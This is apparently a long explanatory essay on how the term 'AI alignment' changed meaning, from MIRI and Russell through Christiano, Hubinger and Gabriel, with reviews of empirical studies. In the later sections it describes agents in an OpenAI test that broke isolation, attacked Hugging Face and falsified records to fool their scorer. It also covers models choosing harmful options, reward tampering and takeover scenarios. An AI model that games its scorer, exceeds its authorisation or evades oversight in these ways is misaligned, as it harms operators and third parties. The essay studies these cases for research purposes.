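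The order of the drafts matters because Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky might have given the field a suggestive name, "alignment", which makes people think of pointing an AI in a direction, and then defined it as whatever was important. The drafts suggest instead that Yudkowsky had a broad subject in mind from early on, adapted a word that Russell was using, and later explained why it was a good one.

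Christiano also argued that the topics on the site all fitted his narrower definition, with the possible exception of conscious minds suffering inside a machine. Most do fit it. MIRI's list of subpages includes corrigibility, informed oversight and the difficulty of describing human values. But it also includes AI arms races, and a "value achievement dilemma" about how life from Earth can achieve most of its potential value, "whether by AI or otherwise". An arms race between governments isn't about an AI's motives, and the second topic isn't limited to AI. These exceptions are few, but we would expect them if Yudkowsky meant his definition literally.

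### The interests of the operators

By 2016, MIRI was also working toward a more modest aim. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues asked how to keep an AI's behavior aligned with the interests of its operators. They also wrote of the operators' intentions, the designers' intentions and risks to society at large, but did not say what to do when these conflict. They imagined a team that asks an AI for a plan to find a cure for Parkinson's disease. The team would probably approve of renting computers to search through possible remedies, but would not approve of filling the world with robotic laboratories that ran experiments quickly and badly damaged the biosphere.

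MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk Taylor gave in 2016, goes further. Taylor wanted to build AI that carries out limited tasks, such as curing cancer or building a million houses. She contrasted this with AI whose goal is to learn human values and do what people would consider good on sufficient reflection. She hoped the first kind would be enough to prevent the most immediate catastrophes, so that researchers could work on the second with less time pressure. Christiano gave much the same reason in 2018 for postponing the question of what is right, which MIRI had already postponed in at least one of its main research programs.

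Taylor and her colleagues kept the same standard of success, however. They wanted guarantees that after a certain period, a system makes "zero significant mistakes". They illustrated one of their eight research areas with a well-known parable in which the US Army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network does remarkably well until somebody notices that it has learned to recognize the weather, because all the Soviet tanks were photographed on a sunny day and the American ones under clouds. Taylor and colleagues wanted a system that would detect that it had never been shown a Soviet tank on a cloudy day and ask about it.

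In her talk, Taylor described a game that makes this requirement precise. A learner receives a series of inputs, each with a true probability y of having some property. Each time, it can give an estimate ŷ, or it can say that it doesn't know and receive a label as evidence. It loses the game if it ever gives an estimate with

|ŷ − y| > ε,

where ε is the largest error the designers will tolerate. It also has to avoid saying "I don't know" too often. A learner can win this game with high probability if the true answer comes from a small, finite set of hypotheses that it already knows about. That assumption fails in the real world, since no learner has the whole universe among its hypotheses.

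The learner's motives make no difference in this game. If an AI confused two kinds of tank while trying to help its operator, Christiano would call that an honest mistake by an aligned system. Taylor and colleagues considered preventing that mistake part of alignment research.

### Christiano's change of vocabulary

Christiano recalled in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* that when he still used the term "control", he used "alignment" only for building AI that shares human preferences or values, which included clarifying what those are.

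Christiano's post of November 2016 supports this recollection. In it he ordered three terms from broadest to most specific: AI safety, AI control and value alignment. Control meant getting an AI to try to do the right thing and not pursue the wrong one, which is very close to what he meant by "alignment" in 2018. In his own usage, then, "alignment" broadened from naming one part of the problem to naming nearly all of it.

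Christiano said he switched terms in 2017, after an email thread with several people from MIRI. Bensinger objected to the word "control" and suggested using "AI alignment" for what Bostrom called the second principal-agent problem.

In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who may have different aims and usually knows more about the work. The standard example is the owner of a company and the manager she hires. Bostrom saw two such problems in a project to build superintelligent AI. The first is between the project's sponsors and its developers, who might secretly build the AI to serve themselves. The sponsors can guard against this with ordinary methods, such as background checks and careful supervision. The second is between the project and the AI. Ordinary methods are less useful here, because a smart enough AI will behave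 well while it knows people are testing it. Bostrom also called this second problem "the control problem".

An owner can protect herself by hiring a manager who shares her aims, but she can also audit the accounts or refuse to let the manager sign checks. Bostrom's problem likewise allows solutions that leave the AI's aims unchanged, such as sealing it in a box. Christiano reasoned that the principal-agent problem is solved if the agent is trying to do what its principal wants, and he took this as his definition of alignment. By late 2018, he thought he had misunderstood Bensinger. He said his definition was narrower than the one in the thread mainly in that it excluded things like boxing.

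Under the compromise discussed in the thread, researchers could either align the AI's incentives or limit the damage if it remained misaligned. In April 2018, after somebody raised the question on the discussion site LessWrong, Christiano and the others discussed it again and more or less settled on a similar two-part definition. They decided not to worry much about the difference, because in practice the new definition covered basically the same problems. Christiano republished his post that fall with the narrower definition still in it, then said he should have updated it first.

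The emails were private, so this history depends on Christiano's account. If his account is right, the emails give little support to Dai's use of the word. Christiano recalled that none of the definitions Bensinger had proposed included defending people's values against manipulation by other AI systems, one of the problems Dai most wanted the word to cover.

Christiano himself did not always use the narrow sense. In *AI alignment topics*, a note for researchers who might want funding, he defined AI alignment as building AI systems that "robustly advance human interests". This is almost MIRI's definition from the 2014 report. It requires the system to succeed, and it refers to people's interests rather than to what an operator wants. The topics he hoped to fund included how to define the right behavior for an AI and how to work out what people would decide if they thought for much longer.

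The note is undated but was probably written in 2017 or later. It mentions logical induction, a theory that MIRI published in September 2016, and the idea that corrigible systems form a broad basin of attraction, which Christiano published in June 2017 but may have had earlier. If the note is that late, he was still willing to use the broad sense around the time of the email thread, and possibly after it.

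### Bensinger's account

In his 2024 account of MIRI's side of the story, Bensinger said that MIRI had coordinated with Russell to introduce the term "AI alignment", largely because it wanted something more neutral than "Friendly AI". Friendly AI research had always been meant to cover the full technical problem of making powerful AI safe and possible to aim. But "Friendliness" suggested that the whole problem was loading the right values into a machine, so a more generic word seemed better. Russell, and later Christiano, had other meanings in mind. MIRI apparently failed to resolve the difference with Russell, and the field ended up with what Bensinger called "a messy patchwork of different definitions".

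He also rejected the idea that the word naturally refers to intentions. Two countries can be aligned for a time because of their circumstances without caring much about each other, and engineers align machine parts, which have no goals. In his view, the narrow meaning won because Russell and Christiano promoted it. He had given up on getting everyone to agree, and suggested saying "intent alignment" or "outcome alignment" when the difference matters.

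This recollection comes from about ten years later, from someone with a position in the dispute, but part of it fits the documents. Yudkowsky's page gave "Friendly AI" as another name for the same field, as one would expect if "alignment" had replaced it. Dai had made a similar point in 2018. He thought MIRI had adopted "alignment" as an exact synonym for "Friendliness", so the new word had to include the old problem of finding out what people really value, which coherent extrapolated volition was meant to solve.

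Bensinger's account supports Dai on the scope of the term but complicates this last step. MIRI changed the name partly because the old one put too much emphasis on values. MIRI's sense of "alignment" was broad mainly because it covered every technical part of making AI safe. It included ethics, but Bensinger did not want people to think of ethics first, which is consistent with his wish in 2017 for a term that would keep people out of debates about moral philosophy.

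### Who was right about the history?

Christiano thought MIRI's 2014 definition was basically the same as his, because doing what the operator wants is one example of a beneficial goal. Dai replied that an operator with mistaken values might want something harmful. An AI that helped her would be aligned in Christiano's sense, but it would not be pursuing a beneficial goal. Dai also thought the word "reliably" in MIRI's definition implied success, since most people would say that an AI that buys oranges for an operator who prefers them pursues its goal more reliably than one that buys her apples.

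Christiano answered that the AI's main goal would still be beneficial even if a mistake led it to pursue a harmful subgoal. He said nobody could demand that an AI never have harmful subgoals, because that would take perfect knowledge of the world. This is a good answer for the apples case, where the AI has its facts wrong, but a weaker one for the operator with mistaken values. If she wants her competitors ruined, and would still want it after learning all the facts, an AI that ruins them has made no mistake. Christiano can reply that "want" means what she would want after ideal reflection, but neither definition's wording includes that idealization.

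Christiano also appealed to practice, saying that essentially all of MIRI's work fitted his narrower definition and that everyone on Arbital's list of alignment researchers was working on the narrower problem. The eight research areas of the 2016 paper do leave out politics and Dai's worries about corrupted values, but several of them fit the two-part definition from the email thread better than the one Christiano published. Impact measures, for example, penalize an AI for having large effects on the world. Taylor and colleagues wanted them partly for cases in which the AI's objective is slightly wrong, where the penalty would limit the damage without correcting the objective.

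| Date | Source | What an aligned AI has to match | Does it have to succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Russell's comment | The values of the human race | Not stated |
| December 2014, later revised | Soares and Fallenstein | Beneficial goals | It must pursue them "reliably" |
| March 2015 to January 2017 | Yudkowsky's page for MIRI | Good outcomes | Yes |
| 2016 | Taylor and colleagues | The operators' interests | Yes |
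| November 2016 | Christiano on "value alignment" | Human preferences | Not stated |
| Undated, probably 2017 or later | Christiano's funding note | Human interests | Yes, "robustly" |
| April 2018 | *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* | What the operator wants | No |

Dai was right that a broader definition came first, and the dates he couldn't find support him. But the broad sense was never established firmly enough to support his argument. Russell's meaning was as old as MIRI's and better known to outsiders, and MIRI's own researchers variously defined alignment in terms of good outcomes, beneficial goals and operators' interests. Christiano accurately described the situation as a "mess of imprecise definitions", but this also counts against his claim that practice had already settled on his definition.

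### Three changes of meaning

People who say that "alignment" became narrower may mean any of three changes. The example of searching for a cure for Parkinson's disease can help distinguish them.

The first change is from values to intentions. An AI that shares the values of the human race will protect the biosphere whether or not the research team cares about it, while an AI that follows the team's intentions will protect it only if the team wants that. Most of this change happened before 2018. Russell wrote about the values of humanity in 2014, and by 2016 Taylor and colleagues were writing about the interests of operators and the intentions of designers. Christiano then replaced "interests" with "wants", but partly reversed that change by idealizing what the operator wants.

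The second change is that alignment came to depend on what an AI attempts rather than what it achieves. Suppose the AI sincerely looks for a plan the team would like, but doesn't realize that its laboratories will poison a river. It is aligned by the 2018 definition but not by Yudkowsky's, and Taylor and colleagues would not have accepted its behavior either. Of the changes, this is the one the documents most clearly connect with Christiano. The nearest precedent is his own 2016 description of "control", which was already about what an AI attempts to do. Russell's robot is only a partial precedent, because although it tries to maximize a function it doesn't know, Russell also wanted it to learn the function.

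The third change is from control by any means to the shaping of motives. Suppose the AI would rather use the laboratories for its own purposes, but the team keeps it in a sealed computer and checks every plan before carrying it out. If the checks work, the team has solved Bostrom's control problem, but the AI still isn't aligned in Christiano's sense. Christiano acknowledged this change. It narrowed the definition Bensinger had proposed by email, but there is less evidence that it narrowed the public meaning of "alignment". Successful containment would satisfy Yudkowsky's definition, which requires only good outcomes. But the same page lists a "nonadversarial principle" among its recommended basic principles, which fits Yudkowsky's dislike of the word "control".

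## Whether an AI's motives can be separated from its competence

Christiano's definition depends on the difference between an AI that isn't trying to help and one that tries and fails. In easy cases, you can tell them apart by seeing how they respond to better information. An assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges will buy oranges once he is told, while a thief won't return a wallet on learning that its owner wants it. Critics have described harder cases, in which it is difficult to say what an AI is trying to do without also describing its capabilities or its situation.

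### Alignment and power

Stuart Armstrong raised one such case in a post titled *ALBA*, named after Christiano's first training scheme. He liked the scheme in practice but doubted that it made sense to increase an "aligned" agent's capacity and keep it "aligned", because he didn't think the word meant anything apart from capacity.

In his example, a reward function r matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in a few unusual ones that people happened to think of. ALBA then trains a series of agents in successive rounds. If nobody looks for strange test cases, the rewards in later rounds will at best get closer and closer to r. Eventually one of the agents is powerful enough to take over, and its trainer has no reason to object because the two have the same objective. The agent pushes the world into circumstances far from ordinary and maximizes r there, probably with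 disastrous results.

Armstrong asked whether the agents had stopped being aligned at An (the agent that did the damage), at A1, or even with the person who started the process. The goal stayed the same, and the reward became dangerous only because the agents became more capable.

Christiano answered that the objection "falls apart" if "aligned" means trying one's best to do what people want. If people can see that maximizing r would be worse for them than staying in control, an agent that still chooses r as its successor's goal has not done its best for them. It might do this for other reasons, such as not knowing how to tell its successor to leave people in control, but Christiano wanted to consider those problems one by one. He added that an agent aligned at a certain capacity tries, with that much ability, to do what people want on every input, and that he had never used "aligned" to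 mean good behavior in everyday situations.

By this standard, A1 was never aligned. It was maximizing r, which matched what people wanted only in ordinary circumstances. An agent with the aim Christiano had in mind would treat r as evidence of what people want and stop relying on it in situations where it was no longer good evidence. This is a good answer to Armstrong's question about when things went wrong. But the two agents may behave identically until one of them is powerful enough to change its circumstances, so engineers watching A1 can't tell which kind they have.

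Armstrong replied that people are easy to manipulate, and that the core problem was establishing what they really want in every circumstance, including exotic ones. He asked whether this was any easier than assuming that the first AI has a friendly utility function. Christiano said he didn't know what Armstrong really wanted even in mundane circumstances, but could easily imagine trying his best to help Armstrong get it, even if Armstrong were an alien. He compared this to a supervised learner, a system that learns from labeled examples. He said such a system is basically trying to do what he wants, though it is weak and may generalize catastrophically to situations it has never seen. Armstrong said that this last point probably summed up his whole objection.

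Christiano thought bad generalization was a separate problem. It could happen even if people trained the AI on the correct reward, and an AI that could reliably maximize any reward it was given would not have this problem. Armstrong disagreed, saying that ALBA seemed unnecessarily complicated if nothing was wrong with the reward.

Another participant pointed out that each agent in ALBA tries to earn only its next reward, so all its ability to plan comes from the overseer who sets that reward. The agent therefore shouldn't be competent in situations where the overseer isn't. This makes Armstrong's takeover less likely by limiting the agent's competence, but it doesn't show that the agent's motives are good. Christiano thought it reasonable to question whether his abstractions made sense, and called this a likely place for his entire approach to fail.

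### The unsafe question

Dai had a different objection, to Shah's division of the problem into motivation and competence. If the division were clean, researchers could solve each half separately and combine the solutions. The older approach allows this in principle, because once someone has specified a good utility function, engineers can plug it into increasingly powerful maximizers. But if researchers solved the motivation half by building a perfect imitation of a person who wants to help H, it isn't clear how they would then add competence.

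They might give the imitation access to an oracle, a superintelligent system that answers questions. In Dai's example, the imitation isn't very careful and usually ends up destroying the world by asking a question that makes the oracle optimize for something harmful. He asked whether this was a failure of motivation, competence, or both.

Shah thought the case was clearly a failure of competence. The imitation would presumably say that it didn't want the world destroyed, and it hadn't predicted that its question would have this effect. A warning would have stopped it, just as a correction from the operator redirects the assistant who buys apples.

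Dai replied that once the oracle starts its harmful work, the system as a whole is no longer trying to do what H wants. He also asked Shah to suppose that safety researchers had worked out in advance which questions were safe. He thought it would be very odd if their work didn't count toward aligning the system.

Shah then explained that he had been thinking only of the imitation. It was aligned, and a list of safe questions would make it more competent. He mostly wouldn't apply the idea to the imitation and the oracle together. If pressed, he would say the combination failed on motivation, mainly because it didn't have a single motivation.

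This answer surprised Dai because iterated amplification also combines a person with a very capable system. In the limit it should approach HCH, which is a large group working together. If nobody can say what such a combination is trying to do, the definition doesn't apply to the scheme it seemed to suit best.

Christiano instead wrote that "trying", as far as it is a useful concept at all, applies to a system of many agents as well as to one. In his view, the oracle is not aligned when it receives questions that cause it to optimize for something harmful, and the person and the oracle together are not aligned in situations where the person would ask such questions. A group whose members have reached an efficient compromise can be described as trying to do one thing. A less coherent system may be trying to do many things, and he preferred the word "benign" for such systems.

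Shah roughly agreed, and suggested that HCH might be one of the few coherent systems with many agents. Dai doubted even this. He argued that the person at the top of HCH might try to help the user by asking for a good approximation of the user's utility function, and then asking which action would maximize it. A well-meaning person who understood corrigibility poorly would then have rebuilt the goal-directed agent that Christiano wanted to avoid.

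### Aligned in which situations?

Dai took Christiano to mean that the system was aligned while the imitation was deciding what to ask, but that its own incompetence made it unaligned once the oracle began working on the unsafe question. Whether a system is aligned would then depend on its situation. Dai asked when one could call an AI *itself* aligned. Perhaps it would be enough to have good reason to expect that people could keep it out of situations where its alignment fails.

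If Christiano's answer is right, competence can affect alignment, because in a system made of several parts, the competence of one part can determine what the whole system ends up trying to do. He had written in 2018 that more knowledge makes an assistant better but not more aligned. This is still true of the imitation by itself, but if the imitation learns which questions are safe, it and the oracle together are unaligned in fewer situations.

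A claim that an AI is aligned is also incomplete until somebody says which situations it covers. Christiano's standard in his reply to Armstrong was every input, which is extremely demanding. A weaker standard may be of little use if the failures are serious enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the imitation asks the oracle one question a day, and that one question in 1,000 is unsafe. The probability that it asks at least one unsafe question in ten years is

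1 − 0.999^3650 ≈ 97%.

The system would be aligned on 99.9 per cent of its questions and would almost certainly cause a disaster.

Dai's suggestion also brings back methods that Christiano had excluded. If alignment depends on the situation, keeping a system out of bad situations is one way to keep it aligned. A filter that blocks unsafe questions does this, even though it works more like a secure box and doesn't improve the system's motives.

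### What training leaves open

Christiano's comparison with evolution suggests that developers can't infer an AI's motives from how they trained it, which would make motives harder to separate from competence. Evolution selected people for reproduction without making that their aim. In his 2021 interview with Filan, Christiano gave the more concrete example of an AI that manages a warehouse's logistics. Reports of how well things are going go back to a data center, and developers may use them months later to train the AI.

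The AI may come to want the warehouse to run well, the numbers that reach the data center to be high, or more of the world's computers to run systems like itself. Christiano said that training, like evolution, doesn't fully determine which of these aims results. All three could lead to the same good work as long as the AI can't interfere with the reports, but an AI that wants high numbers has a strong motive to interfere as soon as it can.

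Not everyone would call this a problem of motive. In a separate exchange about terminology, one researcher argued that programmers who give an AI a particular reward function know its ultimate values, because those values are whatever the function expresses. Another participant asked him whether people ultimately value reproduction, and what he would say about an AI trained with genetic fitness as its reward. He answered that an AI might develop unintended aims by optimizing the right reward badly, and that one could view this as a problem with its capabilities.

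The two sides can agree on every fact about the warehouse AI and still classify it differently. If its real goal is the one its developers rewarded, an AI that wants high numbers has the right goal but pursues it badly. If its real goal is the one it acquired, it is competent but has the wrong goal. Christiano's definition requires the second description because it depends on what the AI is trying to do, not what its training was for.

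### Inner and outer alignment

The safety researcher Evan Hubinger and several colleagues introduced the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" to distinguish the two ways in which training can go wrong. He explained them to Filan in another 2021 interview. Developers train a model on a loss function, which measures how badly it is doing. The trained model may run a search of its own, guided by an objective it has learned. Outer alignment means that the loss function matches what people want, and inner alignment means that the model's own objective matches the loss function.

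If a company scores its warehouse AI by the number of parcels it ships, and the AI learns to ship empty boxes, that is a failure of outer alignment. If the company's scoring is perfect but the AI comes to want more copies of itself, that is a failure of inner alignment. The AI that wants high numbers in the data center is harder to classify, because its aim matches the score the computer records but not the score the company meant to give.

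Hubinger later fitted these terms together with intent alignment:

- Outer alignment and a learned objective that stays true to the training objective give intent alignment.
- Intent alignment and capabilities that hold up in new situations give impact alignment, which means that the AI does nothing people would judge to be bad or catastrophic.

This is close to Shah's division, except that it splits motivation into two parts. A model that is both outer and inner aligned can still cause harm if it isn't competent enough. Inner alignment is also only one way to get good motives, because Hubinger reserved the term for models that carry out a search themselves.

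Hubinger's definition of intent alignment differs from Christiano's, however. He started from an AI's "behavioral objective", which is what the AI appears to be optimizing for. In his definition, an AI is intent aligned if the best possible way of pursuing that objective would be impact aligned. He wanted to capture how the AI would behave if it never made a mistake.

Christiano settled on this wording after a reader asked about a robot whose only objective is to beat a person at chess. A weak robot might seem aligned because all it does is make good moves. A stronger one might discover that it can win by drugging its opponent's tea. Under the revised definition, the weak robot is not aligned either, because drugging the tea may be part of the best way to pursue its objective. By the same reasoning, the answer to Armstrong's question is that A1 was already misaligned if it was maximizing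 r.

The definition makes alignment independent of an AI's present abilities, but applying it still requires separating the AI's motives from its competence. To work out an AI's objective from its behavior, an observer has to know which parts of the behavior are mistakes. Someone who loses a chess game may have wanted to win and played badly, or may have lost on purpose. The moves alone fit both explanations, so the observer needs some independent idea of how good the player is.

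Another reader of Hubinger's scheme considered a human AI researcher who unknowingly builds a dangerous AI. The researcher's intentions are good, so the scheme implies that her capabilities failed to hold up, but the reader couldn't see in what sense they had. Shah also preferred not to divide the problem so finely. He expected performance to improve smoothly with more data and computing power, without a clear line between keeping the right objective and being able to pursue it.

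### Evidence from current models

In his discussion with Dai, Shah said that probably all systems based on deep learning were still too weak for anyone to talk coherently about their motivation. Today's language models write out plans, compare their options and sometimes discuss whether an action is ethical, so researchers have more evidence about their motivation.

One approach is to see whether an AI fails in the same way every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, generally gave each model the same problem at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

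error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same across attempts, and variance is the part that changes. The researchers called variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". A model that always picks the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose errors are completely inconsistent scores 1. The researchers tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety.

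The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. This held even when the researchers compared short and long attempts at the same problem, which were about equally accurate. Larger models in one family were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions and tended to be less coherent on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and is less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

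Bias and variance don't correspond neatly to motive and mistake, though. An assistant who wrongly believes that his employer likes apples will buy apples every week, so his error is all bias, but his motives are good. An AI with a harmful aim might try something different each time and succeed only occasionally, so its behavior would show high variance. Many of the tasks also tested knowledge, and a consistently wrong answer on those probably comes from a false belief. Erratic failures are evidence against a single stable aim, but classifying consistent failures as motive or mistake requires knowing what the AI believed.

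*ManagerBench* (2025) tested language models in scenarios where one option achieves an operational goal but harms people, and many models chose that option. To find out whether they had failed to recognize the harm, the researchers asked them to compare the options on a seven-point scale, where a rating near 1 meant that the option favoring the goal was much more harmful and 4 was neutral. People gave an average rating of 2.14. The models' averages ranged from 1.07 to 2.99, so all of them identified the more harmful option.

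This rules out the explanation that the models couldn't recognize harm. They still might have misjudged how their operator would want them to weigh harm against the goal, which Christiano would count as a mistake. Or the operator might have put the goal first, in which case a model that harmed bystanders could be aligned with its operator. To call the choice a failure of motive in Christiano's sense, researchers would need to know what the model thought its operator wanted.

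Researchers could also ask a model about itself. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) compared 15 models, including some that had become broadly harmful after training on narrow datasets and some that further training had partly or fully repaired. The researchers gave the models choices designed to reveal harmful intentions and asked them to rate themselves on scales such as good to evil and honest to dishonest. Models with more harmful intentions generally behaved more harmfully (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the two orders are identical) and described themselves as more harmful (0.89).

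The self-descriptions therefore helped predict how these models would behave. The evidence is weaker for a model that has learned to hide its aims, because it could choose the harmless options and describe itself as honest. The correlations also do not show whether a "harmful intention" is a lasting aim or a habit of answering in a certain way.

A low rate of harmful actions can be just as ambiguous. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) studied models that had to choose between doing harm to protect an assigned goal and refusing, which meant losing it. The paper points out that a model may score well because it refuses or because it never reaches a decision. Suppose two models each do harm in 5 per cent of trials. One refuses in the other 95 per cent. The other refuses in 5 per cent and reaches no decision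 in the remaining 90 per cent, so it does harm in half of the trials where it reaches a decision. Its low score comes mostly from a lack of competence, and it might do harm more often as it became more competent.

Jaipersaud and Creager also compared the preference implied by the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers with its later actions, such as using a software tool to cause harm. The two need not match. A fictional setting changed the models' preferences, while access to tools and incomplete information changed how often they acted harmfully. A motive that researchers infer in one setting may therefore be a poor guide to another, as one would expect from Dai's argument about situations.

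### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking problems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 had found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of those joined the attack. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records, including the agents' written reasoning. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research.

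The agents mostly seemed to want a passing score. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, had an AI system sort the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It found that 97 were interested in information about, or access to, the program that would score them, and that this was the main motive for about 60. For roughly another 30, the main motive was to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. It also counted 21 that wanted to help other agents or the group. Some agents gave up their own chance of success to gather information for the others.

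These figures are rough, because the researchers did not have time to check the classifications carefully and an agent could have several motives. The AI system they used was GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5 per cent of the agents. They noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and warned that it might have made the agents' reasoning look better than it was.

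The evidence against an honest mistake is stronger. The test instructions specified the method the agents had to use, and many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded that breaking into Hugging Face was part of the intended task. Some wondered whether it was ethical, and at least one refused to take part, but such doubts rarely changed what the agents did. The thief in the opening example doesn't stop when he learns that his victim objects. Most of these agents likewise went ahead already knowing that their operator didn't want the attack, so in Christiano's sense they were not trying to do what their operator wanted.

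A mistake might have contributed. An OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so they may have treated requests from the group as instructions. If so, they were sincerely trying to serve the wrong operator. But this can't be the whole explanation, since the agents recognized that their user had not authorized the attack.

The agents' written reasoning may not fully record what caused their behavior, but it has some value as evidence here. They put a great deal of effort into falsifying records of their actions to fool the scorer but showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, so they were probably not writing it to make a good impression.

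The incident also bears on the prediction by Hägele and colleagues that failures will usually be incoherent. Individual agents made many errors and sometimes got in one another's way, but the group kept working toward the same unwanted end for days, dividing up the work and replacing members whose time had run out. This was closer to Christiano's guess in the 2021 interview that many misaligned systems would fail in mundane ways, such as by finding a slightly improper way to get a good performance review.

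OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents problems that could not be solved by the required method, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually among these. The same model might have done what its operator wanted on a solvable problem. One could say that it was aligned until its task became impossible, or that it had wanted a passing score all along and honest work had been the easiest way to get one. Researchers would have to vary the task and watch what the model did to decide between these descriptions. The three investigators could not run the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, and their work did not cover how its behavior had arisen in training.

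## How researchers and AI companies have used the word since

Christiano could not get everyone to reserve "alignment" for an AI's motives, so he used the term "intent alignment," which became the usual name among safety researchers for what he had defined in April 2018. In a 2019 talk on current work in the field, he said that an AI also has to be competent enough to succeed at what it is trying to do, and that society has to cope with the effects of AI even when the systems work. When Filan asked him in 2021 what alignment was, he said that "a little bit more specifically" he meant intent alignment.

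In Christiano's phrase, the intent is the AI's intent to do what its operator wants. A reader who doesn't know his definition may think the intent is the operator's, and that an intent-aligned AI is one that does what she intends. On that reading, an AI that cares only about its ratings would count as aligned if it booked exactly the flight H had in mind, even though it isn't trying to do what she wants. The assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges would not count, even though it is trying to do what that person wants. When AI companies took up the language of intent, they mostly wrote about the user's intent.

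### The user's intentions

In November 2018, the DeepMind paper *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) defined the agent alignment problem as how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. Its list of earlier work on the problem includes a 2017 piece by Christiano and papers by Taylor and Soares, but not Christiano's April 2018 post.

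Their question sounds like Christiano's, but they judged the answer by a different standard, which was whether the agent's *behavior* accords with the user's intentions. They also wrote that a more capable agent might behave in a more aligned way because it would be better at avoiding unsafe states, whereas Christiano would call that agent more competent rather than more aligned.

The method differs in a similar way. The user gives feedback on the agent's behavior, and a reward model learns from it to predict what she wants. A reinforcement learner then learns to earn high scores from that model. Leike and colleagues described this as separating "what" to achieve from "how" to achieve it, which is close to the split between definition and optimization that Shah wanted to replace. Their plan for harder tasks is closer to Christiano's, because agents trained in one round help the user judge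 the agents in the next, much as copies of A help H in iterated amplification.

They did not address whose preferences an agent should serve, how to combine different people's wishes, or when an agent should disobey. They called these questions obviously important but considered only one agent and one user. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* had left much the same questions open seven months earlier.

### Gabriel's six targets

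Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, took up the question his colleagues had set aside. His *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) distinguished six things an AI might be aligned with. The table applies them, along with Gabriel's objections, to an example that is not his, in which a man asks an AI to buy him cigarettes.

| Target | What the AI does | Objection |
|---|---|---|
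| Instructions | Orders 200 packs, because he typed 200 when he meant 2 | It is too literal, like the wish that King Midas regretted |
| Expressed intentions | Orders the 2 packs he meant | He may intend something foolish, misinformed or unethical |
| Revealed preferences | Orders 2 packs every week, because he always buys them | People choose things that harm them, and those who have had little learn to want little |
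| Informed preferences | Orders what he would choose if he were rational and knew the facts, perhaps nicotine patches | A rational, well-informed person can still want to hurt himself or others |
| Interests | Does whatever is best for his life as a whole | What is good for him may be unfair to someone else |
| Values | Does what it morally ought to do, which may depend on who else breathes the smoke | Somebody has to decide which values, and whose |

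Gabriel credited the second target to Leike and colleagues. Christiano's own definition fits best in the fourth row, because he used "want" for what H would want if she saw the matter clearly. But all six targets describe what the AI does rather than what it tries to do, so an AI that tries to serve a person's informed preferences and misjudges them misses Gabriel's target, though it would be aligned in Christiano's sense.

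Gabriel preferred aligning AI with values. He saw the task as finding fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, not as discovering the true moral theory. Such principles could let people direct an AI within limits. For example, an AI might do as its user asks unless this would harm someone else.

He also questioned what he called the "simple thesis", the hope that engineers could solve the technical problem first and then load whatever values they liked. Reinforcement learning suits utilitarianism, the view that people should maximize total happiness, much better than it suits a morality of rights, under which some acts are wrong however much good they would do. The choice of technique may therefore restrict the choice of ethics, which is a good reason not to postpone the philosophy entirely. The argument applies less to an act-based agent, which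 has no fixed total to maximize and could respect a right because its user wants it to. But an engineer who trains such an agent by reward may run into the problem again.

Researchers who share Gabriel's concern have continued to use "alignment" in the broader sense. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) criticizes alignment research for concentrating on the wishes of a single human operator. *Position* (2024), a paper on alignment between people and AI, follows Gabriel in taking human values as its main goal. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to put into practice. It proposes defining values as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding those they use only as a means to something else. For example, a patient who chooses a doctor for being honest, and would care about honesty even if it didn't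 lead to better treatment, holds honesty as a value. Researchers can learn this by asking the patient how they chose.

### A test for intent

The clearest case of a company taking the definition directly from Christiano is OpenAI's *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), a paper on Codex, a language model that writes code. An appendix cites the 2018 post and calls a model "intent aligned" with a user if and only if it intends to do what the user wants. The OpenAI researchers weren't sure that language models have intentions at all. They thought it more natural to describe Codex as trying to continue text in the same style than as trying to help.

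They turned this idea into an experiment. By their rule, a model is misaligned if it produces B when the user would prefer A, as long as two other things are true:

- The model is capable of producing A.
- The model is capable of telling the situations in which the user wants A from those in which she wants B.

The researchers wrote a subtly wrong solution to each of 30 programming problems. They then gave Codex 158 new problems, each preceded by three worked examples that were either all correct or all subtly wrong. Codex wrote worse code after the wrong examples, even though its performance after the correct ones showed that it could do better. Telling it to write correct code regardless of the examples helped only a little. The gap was wider in larger models, so by this measure misalignment grew with ability.

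Strange input might have confused the model, which would be a failure of competence. The researchers thought this unlikely to explain much, because Codex had learned from public code full of similar bugs. They did not directly show that the model could tell when a user wanted correct code, but assumed that a little extra training would teach it to recognize the instruction.

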